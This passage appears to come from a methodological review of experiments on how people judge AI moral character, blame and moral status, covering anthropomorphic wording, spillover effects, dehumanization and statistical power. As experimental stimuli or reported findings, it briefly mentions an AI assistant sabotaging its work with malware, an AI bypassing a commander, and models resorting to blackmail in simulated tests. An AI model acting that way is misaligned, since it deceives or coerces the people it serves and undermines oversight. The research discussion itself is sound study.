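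Warm conversation also does not always make a chatbot seem more moral. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each person first spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot that was either supportive, with emojis, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave a prewritten answer to a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to prevent greater harm or refusing to cause any harm. Lives were at stake in half of the dilemmas.

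Zhang told Dolan that style alone did not strongly affect how much moral agency or moral emotion people saw in the chatbot, and that the stakes mattered more. When nobody could die, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and to trust it more. In life-or-death dilemmas, they saw more moral agency and moral emotion in the formal one, particularly when it recommended the trade-off.

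Zhang and Zhao conclude that people want a chatbot's manner to fit the situation. This is plausible, since few people want emoji in advice about a life-or-death decision. But the experiment had eight combinations of style, answer and stakes, with an average of about 56 people in each, a small number for testing a pattern that depends on several factors at once. The researchers also varied how the chatbot behaved, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that people only read about.

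People also saw slightly more moral emotion in the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person than when it refused. Zhang suggests that they took its acceptance as concern for saving lives. An experimenter who assumed that refusing was the "kind" answer would have predicted the opposite, so it is worth pretesting how people interpret a chatbot's choice before using that choice to represent a virtue.

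### Human-like wording when the AI behaves badly

Four studies with 1,020 participants provide the most direct test of whether wording affects judgments of a badly behaved AI's character. The researchers varied how human-like the wording was, which they call lexical anthropomorphism. The results below come from OwnYourAI's *Lexical Anthropomorphization Influences on Moral Judgments of AI Bad Behavior*, a summary of the research by an AI consulting company. The summary gives the direction of the results but no averages or significance tests, so the size of the effects is unclear.

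Human-like wording and human-like design had little overall effect on moral judgments, especially when the AI had only made an error. The main exception was that participants who read a highly human-like description thought the AI more capable of being dishonest.

Dishonesty might be the exception because lying requires a speaker to know or believe one thing and want someone else to believe another. Describing an AI as something that "knows" and "wants" things attributes both mental states to it. Harm requires neither, since a machine with no mind can crush someone's hand. Human-like wording could therefore make an AI seem able to lie without making it seem more harmful.

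On this explanation, the result reflects perceived mind as much as character. Nearly all honest adults are capable of lying, so "How capable is Pellin of being dishonest?" and "How honest is Pellin?" are different questions. A human-like description could raise ratings on the first without lowering ratings on the second. An experimenter should ask both before concluding that the wording makes a chatbot seem untrustworthy.

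The effect may also be a chance finding. Measuring six vices in each of four studies would give 24 comparisons. At the usual .05 threshold, about one of them would be expected to reach significance even if wording had no effect. The dishonesty result would be much more convincing if it had appeared in several of the studies or if the researchers had predicted it. Until someone predicts the dishonesty result in advance and replicates it, it is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

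The type of violation was the strongest predictor of the judgments and mattered more than how the researchers described the AI. Harm and degradation led to the broadest negative views of the AI's character, and subversion also led to very negative ones. These labels come from moral foundations theory, which sorts wrongs by the value they violate. Banks used scenarios with the same labels in the interviews, and they illustrate how different such violations can be. The last column gives a way a participant might explain each one without seeing a vice in it.

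| Violation | What the AI does in Banks's scenario | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | It tells a user who wants a confidence boost that they may be a flop | A clumsy attempt at tough love |
| Degradation | It advises a user to fill a paper with disorder and contradiction | A malfunction |
| Subversion | It goes over a commander's head and sends its military advice to superiors | A setting that escalates urgent advice |
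| Dishonesty | It invents absurd attractions for a vacation in Hawaii | A factual error |

The scenarios differ in stakes, strangeness and tone as well as in the value the AI violates. An experiment with one story for each type of violation can't show whether people mind degradation more than dishonesty or just found one story more disturbing. To compare the types, researchers need several stories of each.

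Behavior unsurprisingly mattered more than wording. Participants who learn that an AI insulted a discouraged user have direct evidence about its character, and a few human-like verbs add little. But this can't fully explain the weak effect of wording, because Plagge and Jucks's chatbot did nothing wrong, and human-like wording had no significant effect on its perceived warmth either.

Human-like descriptions could still affect blame differently from judgments of character, since Joo's did raise blame for the AI in one study. The four studies also suggest that the two judgments can diverge within the same people. Participants who cared more about power, wealth and influence thought the AI less capable of dishonesty but held it more responsible for its bad behavior. A single score for "moral judgment" would have hidden this pattern. OwnYourAI presents it as a way for people to shift responsibility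 away from themselves, but these participants might equally have taken the practical view that an AI is a product that can fail but can't lie.

### Drifting away from the assigned description

Some participants seem to have stopped seeing the AI as the researchers described it. OwnYourAI calls this "prime drift". A participant reads a description of the AI as human-like, then sees it behave badly, which conflicts with what the description led them to expect. The participant resolves the conflict by deciding that the AI is just a program, and judges it less severely.

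If this happens often, human-like wording will lose its effect just when the experimenter measures it. Someone who reads that Pellin "thinks about" a question may believe it until Pellin recommends a fatal dose. A software fault may then seem a better explanation than carelessness on Pellin's part.

Older experiments with robots give some independent evidence that bad behavior can reduce perceived mind. In the first experiment in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020), 125 people read about a caregiver robot and an elderly man who trips. The robot attacks him in one version and fails to support him in the other. People saw less agency and consciousness in the robot that attacked, though not significantly less capacity for experience.

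This result is hard to interpret because one of the seven agency questions asked whether the robot understood right from wrong, and attacking an old man is itself evidence that it didn't. Participants also rated the attack 2.86 on average, on a scale from "definitely accidental" (1) to "definitely intentional" (7). Many of them apparently thought the robot had malfunctioned, which is consistent with drift but makes the robot a poor example of malice.

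In the second experiment, 112 people saw a picture of the robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to help him, or doing nothing. The helpful robot scored 3.39 for experience (the capacity to feel), the attacker 2.67 and the unresponsive robot 2.42. Swiderska and Küster conclude that people deny mental states to harmful robots. But the attacker scored no lower than the robot that did nothing, so these ratings suggest that helping made a robot seem more capable of feeling, not that attacking made it seem less capable.

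A third experiment used animations in which a human or a robot either kicked the man or ran to help him. The 129 participants saw less experience, agency and consciousness in the attacker than in the helper, whether the character was a human or a robot, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to machines. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show whether the attack lowered the ratings or the help raised them.

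The first experiment also varied whether participants read only about the robot's actions or about its internal states as well. This wording did not significantly affect how much of a mind the robot seemed to have (p = .101), or how wrong (p = .573) or intentional (p = .673) its behavior seemed. With about 31 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects, so the wording may still have a small effect.

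Participants can lose track of how an AI was described even if it does nothing wrong. Plagge and Jucks asked students which type of description they had read a few minutes earlier. Of the 156 who had read the technical one, 150 (96%) answered correctly, compared with only 100 of the 151 (66%) who had read the human-like one. The remaining third of that group may have fallen back on what they already believed about chatbots, or the description may not have been very human-like to begin with.

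Students made a different mistake about kindness. About 85% of those who had read the kindness cues recalled them correctly, but only about 45% of those who hadn't read any recalled that there were none. The basic description was probably friendly enough to make the chatbot seem kind without the cues. That would also explain why it scored well above the midpoint for warmth in every group.

To measure drift, an experimenter can ask participants what they think Pellin is, once immediately after they read its description and again after the incident. The scale could run from "a program that follows instructions" to "something that makes its own decisions". The first answer shows whether the description worked, and any change in the second shows whether the incident undid that effect. Because the first question might itself fix people's opinions, a random half of the participants should be asked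 only after the incident.

Excluding people whose view of the chatbot drifted would undo the random assignment, because those who still see a chatbot as human-like after it misbehaves probably differ from those who don't. They may be more trusting, lonelier or less familiar with AI. Plagge and Jucks sensibly kept everyone in their main analysis, including the students who misremembered the description.

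### From one bad act to a bad character

A single bad act can affect judgments of unrelated traits. In the four studies on human-like wording, participants who saw an AI commit one kind of violation also thought it more capable of other kinds. OwnYourAI calls this a "horn effect", the opposite of the halo effect, in which one good quality improves the whole impression. Judgments of dishonesty seem to have been partly exempt from this effect. Participants generally rated dishonesty as the AI's least likely vice, unless they had seen the AI being dishonest.

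This makes sense if people think dishonesty requires more of a mind than other vices do. If participants rate Pellin as cruel after it insults a customer, and then as dishonest, the dishonesty rating may only reflect a general dislike. Asking about a trait unrelated to the insult, such as punctuality, helps show how much that dislike affects other ratings.

The damage can also spread to other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about a company assistant that was either a human or an AI. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind on its work. In the neutral version, it downloads ordinary software and continues working.

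Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law even if an authority figure told it not to. Manoli and colleagues call this negative moral agency. But rating what someone is likely to do is close to judging their character, and it doesn't measure blame for the sabotage.

In the first study, with 720 people, one chatbot's sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. One human assistant's sabotage raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. These increases did not differ significantly, so the study showed no clear double standard.

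The second study, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal. A pilot study had found that this name suggested a human less strongly than "Jordan" and a machine less strongly than "XZ103". Participants now rated all AIs and all humans instead of only assistants.

| Expected immoral behavior | After neutral act | After sabotage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
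| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One AI's sabotage made people expect worse behavior from AIs in general and lowered their ratings of how much moral concern AIs deserve. One human's sabotage hardly affected their opinion of humanity. Giving the AI an individual name therefore didn't stop people from judging other AIs by its behavior. The name may have reduced this effect, but the second study can't show that, because the researchers changed the name, the size of the group and the number of groups that participants rated all at once.

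Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly as a group when one of them misbehaves. The sabotage did worsen participants' expectations of AIs more than their expectations of humans, but even afterward they expected less immoral behavior from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans in general (4.15). Participants had a low opinion of human conduct from the start, so one more dishonest employee gave them no new reason to lower it.

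Drawing wider conclusions from one AI than from one person isn't clearly unfair either. Most people know thousands of humans, directly or from the news, and far fewer AIs. Many chatbots also run on models from the same few companies, so a fault in one may well exist in others, whereas two human assistants have no such common origin. Participants who reason this way aren't applying a double standard, though we can't tell from the experiment how many did.

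The story gives the AI an oddly human motive for sabotage, since software has no obvious need for an excuse to fall behind with its work. In each study, roughly a fifth or a sixth of the people recruited gave incomplete answers or failed the comprehension and attention checks. Manoli and colleagues say that more people than expected failed to identify whether the assistant was a human or an AI, and suspect that describing an AI in human terms confused them. Those who remained may have been unusually attentive, or unusually willing to accept an AI with human motives.

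If one incident affects judgments this widely, an experimenter can't treat several incidents as separate tests. Suppose participants read that Pellin insulted a customer, then that it invented a side effect, and rate its honesty after each. The second rating will partly reflect the insult. Randomizing the order shows how large this influence is, and giving each participant only one incident avoids it.

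## Measuring concern for the system and effects on views of people

To find out whether people feel moral concern for Pellin, researchers can ask them how wrong it is to insult or delete it, or whether rules should protect such systems. They can also ask which of two systems it would be worse to harm.

### Ratings and protections

Pauketat and colleagues had participants read about Corion, an invented AI assistant whose boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, six statements about how people should treat AI, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", and three about whether fairness applies to it.

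In one experiment with 256 people, half read that Corion felt "intense pleasure" at a cool breeze and the other half read that it felt nothing. The description of pleasure raised Corion's perceived sentience from 6.5 to 69.4 out of 100 (d = 2.91) but increased moral concern only slightly. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on the treatment scale (d = 0.24, p = .054) and about 0.4 points on the fairness scale (d = 0.26).

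One likely reason is that both scales measure attitudes toward robots and AIs in general. Someone could think it wrong to overwork Corion and still see no reason to respect a spam filter. Questions about Corion itself might have shown a larger effect.

The largest experiment, with 1,451 people, varied sentience and autonomy separately. Concern was lowest when Corion had neither, and it was not significantly higher when Corion had both than when it had one. But no group read a neutral description, so the repeated statements that Corion could not feel or act by itself may have lowered concern.

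Support for protections is harder to interpret, because people can want to protect a chatbot for the sake of humans. Guingrich and Graziano (2024) argue in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* that moral protection for AI is worth considering whether or not the AI is conscious, since people who abuse chatbots may go on to abuse each other. Someone who agrees could support a rule against insulting Pellin without any concern for it. The question should therefore specify "for Pellin's own sake".

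Anger alone is also weak evidence of concern for a robot. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot, and measured their anger, among other things. They conclude that a robot's human-likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, but viewers may have been angry because of what the attack suggested about the attacker.

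### Choosing between systems

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between profiles whose features vary at random. The random variation lets researchers estimate each feature's effect separately.

The researchers chose 11 features, partly from earlier research and partly from a pretest in which people rated 24 candidates. The features described what an AI does, not what it feels, because some people think that no AI can feel anything. For example, a profile could state how far an AI "expresses emotions", but not whether it has any.

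The 1,163 participants, all US residents, first read that most people think it very wrong to harm a child but not very wrong to harm a rock. They then saw two "artificial beings" side by side in a table and chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 of these choices and saw the same seven of the 11 features each time, but the levels of those features changed.

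The table shows how much each feature changes an AI's chance of being chosen. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison is between an AI that has the feature "to a great extent" and one that has it "not at all".

| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Moral judgment (acts on judgments of right and wrong) | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | 18.4 |
| Cooperation with humans | 17.6 |
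| Body (human-like body or no body) | 15.9 |
| Damage avoidance | 12.2 |
| Purpose (social companionship or entertainment) | 11.5 |
| Ability to use human language | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 10.6 |
| Complexity of its program | 9.1 |
| Intelligence ("to a great extent" or "somewhat") | 8.4 |

Human-like bodies had only the fifth-largest effect, although the paper's abstract mentions them first. A robot-like body added 6.6 points compared with no body. The two largest effects did not differ significantly from each other, and both were significantly larger than the third, emotion recognition.

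Ladak, Harris and Anthis point out that four of the top five features help an AI interact well with people. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and feel concern for it only if it seems to mean well. This explanation fits moral judgment and cooperation, but emotion expression is harder to classify. An AI that expresses emotions might express rage, and people may choose such an AI because it seems able to suffer.

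Acting independently and making moral judgments each increased people's concern for an AI. These results also count against a simple version of moral typecasting, the idea that people see others as either agents or patients. On that view, an AI with these features should look like an agent and receive less concern.

### Separating emotions from a body

Suppose an experimenter gives Pellin a human-like body and has it express emotions, then compares it with a version with neither. If people think it worse to harm the first, the reason could be the body, the emotions or both. A conjoint experiment varies the two independently, so participants see all four combinations. The invented figures below show how often participants might choose each version as the worse one to harm.

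| | No body | Human-like body | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses no emotions | 31% | 47% | 39% |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | 53% | 69% | 61% |
| Average | 42% | 58% | 50% |

Expressing emotions raises the average by 22 points, from 39% to 61%. Having a body raises it by 16 points, from 42% to 58%. Testing only the versions with both features or neither would have given 69% and 31%, but would not have shown how much of the 38-point difference was due to each feature.

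Even when a profile's features vary at random, participants can fill in what it leaves out. Someone who reads that an AI expresses emotions may picture a face. In the real experiment, about four in eleven participants never saw the body feature, so part of the effect of emotion expression may come from bodies they imagined. Researchers could check this by testing whether emotion expression had a smaller effect on participants who saw the body feature.

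### What the choices leave out

The experiment described each AI with a table of seven ratings, which is not how people encounter chatbots. Showing two AIs side by side also draws attention to differences that a user of one chatbot might never think about, and the choices were hypothetical. The 22-point effect of emotion expression therefore doesn't predict how customers would treat a Pellin that says it is sad.

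The choices also show only which AI people would protect first, not how much concern they have for AIs overall. A participant who thought it perfectly acceptable to harm any AI still had to choose one. Forcing a choice avoids the floor effects that trouble rating scales, but an experimenter should always ask separately whether harming an artificial being could ever be wrong, as the researchers did here.

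The ranking depends partly on wording. "To a great extent" may suggest a bigger change in moral judgment than in complexity, and "harm" could mean kicking a robot or deleting a program. When the researchers asked 20 new people about this, most understood "harm" as any physical or psychological damage. Almost half said they had chosen AIs with features that made them seem more human.

### If machines seem more human, people may seem less so

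A human-like description could also change how participants see people. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) starts from research on how examples affect judgments of a whole category. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less. Psychologists call this assimilation, because the judgment of the category moves towards the example.

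Kim and McGill argue that a machine that seems to have feelings becomes relevant to how people think about humans. Since people still see less mind in the machine than in a human, their idea of humans shifts down towards it. They then see slightly less humanity in others (dehumanization) and so care less about how others are treated. A machine that is too unlike a person should instead serve as a contrast and make people seem more human.

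They tested this in five main experiments with 1,908 people in total. The first two used videos of the same robot, and the other three used written descriptions. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

| Study | More emotional version | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot dances | Robot does parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1–7) | 3.04 against 2.64 |
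| 2 | Robot dances | Robot does parkour | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 3.32 against 2.99 |
| 2 | Dancing robot also has X-ray and infrared vision | Parkour robot has them too | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 2.83 against 3.16 |
| 3 | AI therapist responds to emotions | AI summarizes survey answers | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 3.12 against 2.86 |
| 4 | Article says AI understands emotions | Article says it doesn't | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% against 52% |
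| 5 | Virtual assistant adapts to customers' emotions | Virtual assistant summarizes customers' details | Donated a bonus to support staff's mental health | 37% against 50% |

The working conditions in Study 1 included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing workers in tiny capsule rooms. In Study 4, participants read about Amazon's treatment of its warehouse workers, then chose between Amazon and Costco gift cards for a real prize draw. The researchers took choosing Amazon as a sign that this treatment bothered participants less.

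The reversal in Study 2 is the best evidence for the theory. If emotional robots increased dehumanization simply by making people feel threatened or inferior, adding superhuman vision should have increased it further. Study 3 also included an AI that made medical diagnoses. Participants saw it as having more agency than the survey program but not significantly more experience, and it did not significantly increase dehumanization (2.92 against 2.86).

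To measure the supposed shift directly, Studies 4 and 5 had participants rate AI and people on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). In Study 4, the article about emotionally capable AI raised AI's rating from 26.6 to 40.9 and lowered that of a random stranger from 83.4 to 77.8. In Study 5, the rating for a human customer service operator fell from 88.3 to 83.7. Both declines were modest (d = 0.27 and 0.23), and participants still rated people as far more human than AI.

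The effects on behavior have other possible explanations. In Study 5, only the comparison description mentioned human operators, when it said that the assistant's summary saved customers from repeating themselves to an operator. Participants who read that description may have donated more because it reminded them that the staff existed. In Study 4, an article praising AI's emotional abilities might have made a technology company like Amazon more appealing.

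Kim and McGill tested their explanation with mediation analyses and found a significant path from seeing AI as more human, through seeing people as less human, to the gift card choice or donation. But the path was weak, with a coefficient of 0.04 in Study 4, where the total effect was 0.51, and 0.03 in Study 5, where the total effect was 0.54. By this rough comparison, the proposed mechanism accounts for less than a tenth of either effect, so the descriptions probably influenced behavior mainly in other ways.

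One item on the dehumanization scale asks whether a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". After reading about a sensitive AI therapist, participants may find "like a robot" less insulting and agree more readily, without thinking any less of people. In Study 3, the effect was significant only for the half of the scale that contains this item. But this item can't explain all the results, because the other half, which has items such as "like an animal", showed the same reversal in Study 2.

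### A robot and a stranded climber

Spaccatini, Corlito and Sacchi (2023), in *New dyads?*, give a different account of how robots might affect concern for people. They apply moral typecasting to pairs. After seeing a robot that seems like an agent, people should see the next person more as a patient and feel more empathy for them, while a robot that seems like a patient should reduce that empathy.

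The 269 participants, mostly young Italian women, were recruited through a link passed from person to person. Some first had a short scripted chat with a robot called Atlas. Everyone then saw a picture in which Atlas looked either human-like or like an object, rated its mind, and saw a picture of a man in serious trouble on a mountain. Ten questions measured their empathy for him on a seven-point scale.

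Empathy for the climber averaged 4.73 after the human-like robot and 4.97 after the object-like one (p = .018), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This agrees with Kim and McGill's results. But people who had chatted with the robot felt more empathy than those who had not (5.04 against 4.64). Chatting had made the robot seem more capable of agency, but it had not significantly increased the robot's perceived capacity for experience, and their theory requires that increase.

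The mediation analysis also fits the theory. Perceived agency predicted more empathy for the climber, and perceived experience predicted less. Kim and McGill found a similar pattern in Study 3, where perceived agency was associated with less dehumanization once they controlled for experience, but they dismissed it as an artifact of the analysis. They may be right, because agency and experience ratings tend to rise together, and when two related measures are in the same analysis, one can appear to have the opposite effect. The medical AI in Study 3 also supports their reading, because it raised perceived agency without significantly raising perceived experience, and people did not dehumanize others any less.

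The chat may also have worked simply by putting people in a more sociable mood through a few minutes of friendly conversation. The other group did nothing in its place, so the experiment can't rule this out. Most of the chat's effect on empathy remained after accounting for perceived agency and experience. Spaccatini and colleagues urge caution because they ran only one experiment.

### Does the treatment of chatbots carry over to people?

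Kim and McGill predict that seeing a mind in AI makes people treat others worse. Guingrich and Graziano (2024) propose that the effect depends on how people treat the AI. In their account, someone who sees a chatbot as conscious uses the same mental model for it as for a person, so habits formed with one carry over to the other. Insulting such a chatbot or being kind to it would be practice for treating people the same way. They reject the idea that venting at a chatbot brings relief and makes people gentler with each other, partly because research on anger suggests that venting can increase aggression.

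This is a theory paper with no new data, and the studies it reviews support only parts of the argument. In one study, researchers followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks and found that children's aggressive tone towards it sometimes spread to friends and family. One parent thought their son shouted at people because shouting worked on the device, but a child can learn that shouting works without thinking the device is conscious.

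In another study, 184 people played a video game with a partner they believed to be either a human or a computer, then had a chance to be generous to a stranger. After a cooperative game, those who thought their partner was human were more generous. This suggests that beliefs about a partner can affect later behavior towards other people. But being told that a partner is human changes much more than how conscious the partner seems.

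In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how much people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

Within the chatbot group, people who anthropomorphized Replika more reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), usually for the better. However, the researchers did not randomize how human-like Replika seemed, and people who enjoyed it may have given high ratings on both measures. Even among people rating word games, the correlation was 0.33, which suggests that some of the Replika correlation reflects a general habit of giving high ratings. The study also asked people about their relationships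 but did not observe how they treated anyone.

The central claim, that perceiving AI as conscious causes people's treatment of it to carry over to other people, therefore remains untested. Human-like presentation may not even increase perceived consciousness. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot seem more human-like without making it seem significantly more conscious. A project at the Oxford Internet Institute, running until December 2026, is examining whether language models change how people see others and whether this affects helping and harming.

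An experiment with Pellin could test the two theories. Participants would read either the human-like or the machine-like description, follow instructions to be polite or rude to Pellin, and then decide whether to donate part of their payment to a stranger. Kim and McGill's theory predicts smaller donations after the human-like description, whether participants were polite or rude, if that description makes Pellin seem more capable of feeling. Guingrich and Graziano's theory predicts that the human-like description will increase donations after politeness and reduce them after rudeness.

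## Interpreting a finding of no effect

Suppose people who read the human-like description of Pellin blame it about as much as people who read the machine-like one, and the small difference in blame isn't statistically significant. The wording may have no effect on blame, or an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Participants may also not have taken in the wording that differed between the descriptions, in which case the experiment hasn't tested its effect.

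Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, describes several ways a framing can fail to register. Estimates of inattention in survey experiments often range from 15% to 40% of participants, and the two descriptions of Pellin look much the same to someone who skims. Attentive readers may notice "thinks about it" and still picture Pellin as they did before. Others may have heard for years that chatbots "think", so they learn little from reading it again. Each of these shrinks the measured effect towards zero, even if human-like language does influence people in daily life.

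A manipulation check helps distinguish these cases. If readers of the human-like description attribute clearly more mind to Pellin but don't blame it more, that is evidence against the idea that perceived mind drives blame. If they don't attribute more mind to it, the result shows only that this wording had little effect.

### The smallest effect an experiment can detect

An experiment's power is its probability of producing a significant result if the true effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual two-sided threshold of .05, the smallest effect that gives 80% power is approximately

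d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. The extra 0.84 leaves enough room for chance that four estimates in five will still clear that line.

| Group sizes | √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) | Smallest detectable d |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.200 | 0.56 |
| 175 and 162 | 0.109 | 0.31 |
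| 366 and 352 | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| 1,570 and 1,570 | 0.036 | 0.10 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so a nonsignificant result from two groups of 50, roughly the size of Joo's third study, is almost no evidence against a small effect. If Pellin's description raised ratings of moral agency by only 1.4 points out of 100, as the correlations in Ladak and colleagues' survey suggested, and those ratings had a standard deviation of 28, d would be 0.05 and the experimenter would need about 6,300 people per group.

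Power helps researchers plan an experiment. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is more useful, because it shows which effects the experiment has ruled out. On a 100-point scale, intervals from −1 to 1 and from −12 to 15 are both "nonsignificant", but only the first is good evidence that any effect is negligible.

Asking people the same question before and after they read the description can make an experiment more sensitive. Some people always judge machines harshly, and subtracting each person's first answer from their second removes that difference between people. If the two answers have correlation r and equal variance, comparing changes multiplies the smallest detectable effect by √(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.8, groups of 175 and 162 could detect an effect of 0.19 instead of 0.31, as if the experiment had 2.5 times as many people. Subtraction doesn't help when r = 0.5, and it increases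 the smallest detectable effect when r is lower. Adjusting statistically for the first answer is safer, because it multiplies the smallest detectable effect by √(1 − r²), which is never more than 1.

The usual worry about asking the question beforehand is that people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking beforehand improved precision considerably and hardly changed the estimated effects. A partial replication with 13,163 US adults, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reaches the conclusion in its title. Asking beforehand is difficult with Pellin because participants can't rate its blame for an accident before they read about it. The experimenter could first ask about a similar mistake by another chatbot,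 but the two answers would correlate less and the question would hint at the purpose of the study.

### Human-like and plain articles about AI

Hou and colleagues applied their editing rules to published articles like those people find online. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States with no background in computer science, and kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test. Four groups read, in either human-like or plain wording, about language models or recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. A fifth group read warnings about the dangers of AI.

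Before and after reading, all participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, whether testing can make AI safe, and AI's overall impact on society. For responsibility, they read six short scenarios each time and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. The table shows the AI's average rank.

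| Articles | Wording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Human-like | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| Language models | Plain | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| Recommendation systems | Human-like | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Recommendation systems | Plain | 2.22 | 2.19 |

If human-like wording makes people hold AI more responsible, the AI's rank should be closer to 1 in the human-like groups than in the plain ones. It was about 0.06 closer to 1 with the articles on language models, but about 0.04 farther from 1 with the articles on recommendation systems.

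Hou and colleagues judged such differences with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 7 in favor of no effect means the data are seven times as likely if the wording has no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability of no effect at about 88%. The researchers treated factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives the factors in favor of no effect for seven of the 13 outcomes.

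| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| Developer's responsibility | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI's responsibility | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Loss of control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| Whether AI will match teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| Impact on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

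With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors from 3.8 to 9.2, and was inconclusive only on the question about teachers. The paper's first title, *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, assumed an effect, while the later title is a question about whether there is one.

Combining the data from the two technologies hides some disagreement between their results. The factor for the user's responsibility is higher in the combined data than in either half because the two small differences pointed in opposite directions and canceled out. Both differences may be noise, but a direct test of whether the wording worked differently for the two technologies was inconclusive on this outcome.

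A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect would typically be about one eighth of the width of the scale, or 0.25 positions in the responsibility ranking. They call this small but meaningful, though judging from the published results it is about half a standard deviation for the AI's rank, which is conventionally a medium effect. A Bayes factor favors "no effect" more easily when the alternative predicts medium effects than when it predicts small ones.

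Their sensitivity analysis, which covers 26 comparisons (13 for each technology), shows how much this matters. At the expected effect size the researchers chose, 17 comparisons favored no effect. When they halved that size, only 5 did, and the rest were inconclusive. When they increased it by half, 22 did. They describe the results as generally consistent, which is true in that no comparison ever gave more than weak support for an effect. But the data are much better evidence against medium effects than against small ones.

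A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the AI's rank, calculated from the published Bayes factors and p-values for both technologies combined, runs from about −0.08 to 0.06 positions. In one study, Joo found that blame increased by 11% of the scale, which would be 0.22 positions here. The wording of these articles evidently had a much smaller effect, if any. However, Joo described the AI that caused the harm, whereas these participants read about language models in general and then judged other, unnamed systems.

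### What the warnings show

A finding of no effect is more convincing if the same experiment could have detected an effect. The fifth group served as a check on this. Its 97 members read excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report on models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests.

Their rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and the Bayes factor in favor of a change was 147,324. In the other four groups, this rating rose slightly, by 0.05 to 0.13 points. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37) but rose in the other groups. So people did read the articles, the questions could detect a change of mind, and participants were willing to contradict an answer they had given less than an hour earlier.

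However, the warnings did not shift views about responsibility. For the user and the developer, the Bayes factors favored no change (4.83 and 3.27). For the AI, the result was inconclusive, with its average rank moving from 2.24 to 2.17. The warnings may have had little to do with who is at fault when a restaurant's chatbot gets the opening hours wrong. But nobody has shown that a text of this kind can change these rankings, so the finding of no effect on blame is less secure than the one on AI's impact on society.

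Hou and colleagues also never asked participants how human-like AI seemed, so the experiment lacks a manipulation check. The closest substitute is a writing task that participants did before and after reading. They described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. If people had absorbed the wording of the articles, they might have used more such phrases. The Bayes factor for both technologies combined was 2.9 in favor of no difference, just short of the researchers' threshold. But people can notice a style without copying it, so it is unclear whether the human-like articles made AI seem more human without changing opinions, or didn't make it seem more human at all.

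The reading test may have left better readers in one language-model group than in the other. It is a smaller concern for the groups that read about recommendation systems, where only 9 people failed it in one group and 10 in the other.

### Trust in invented products

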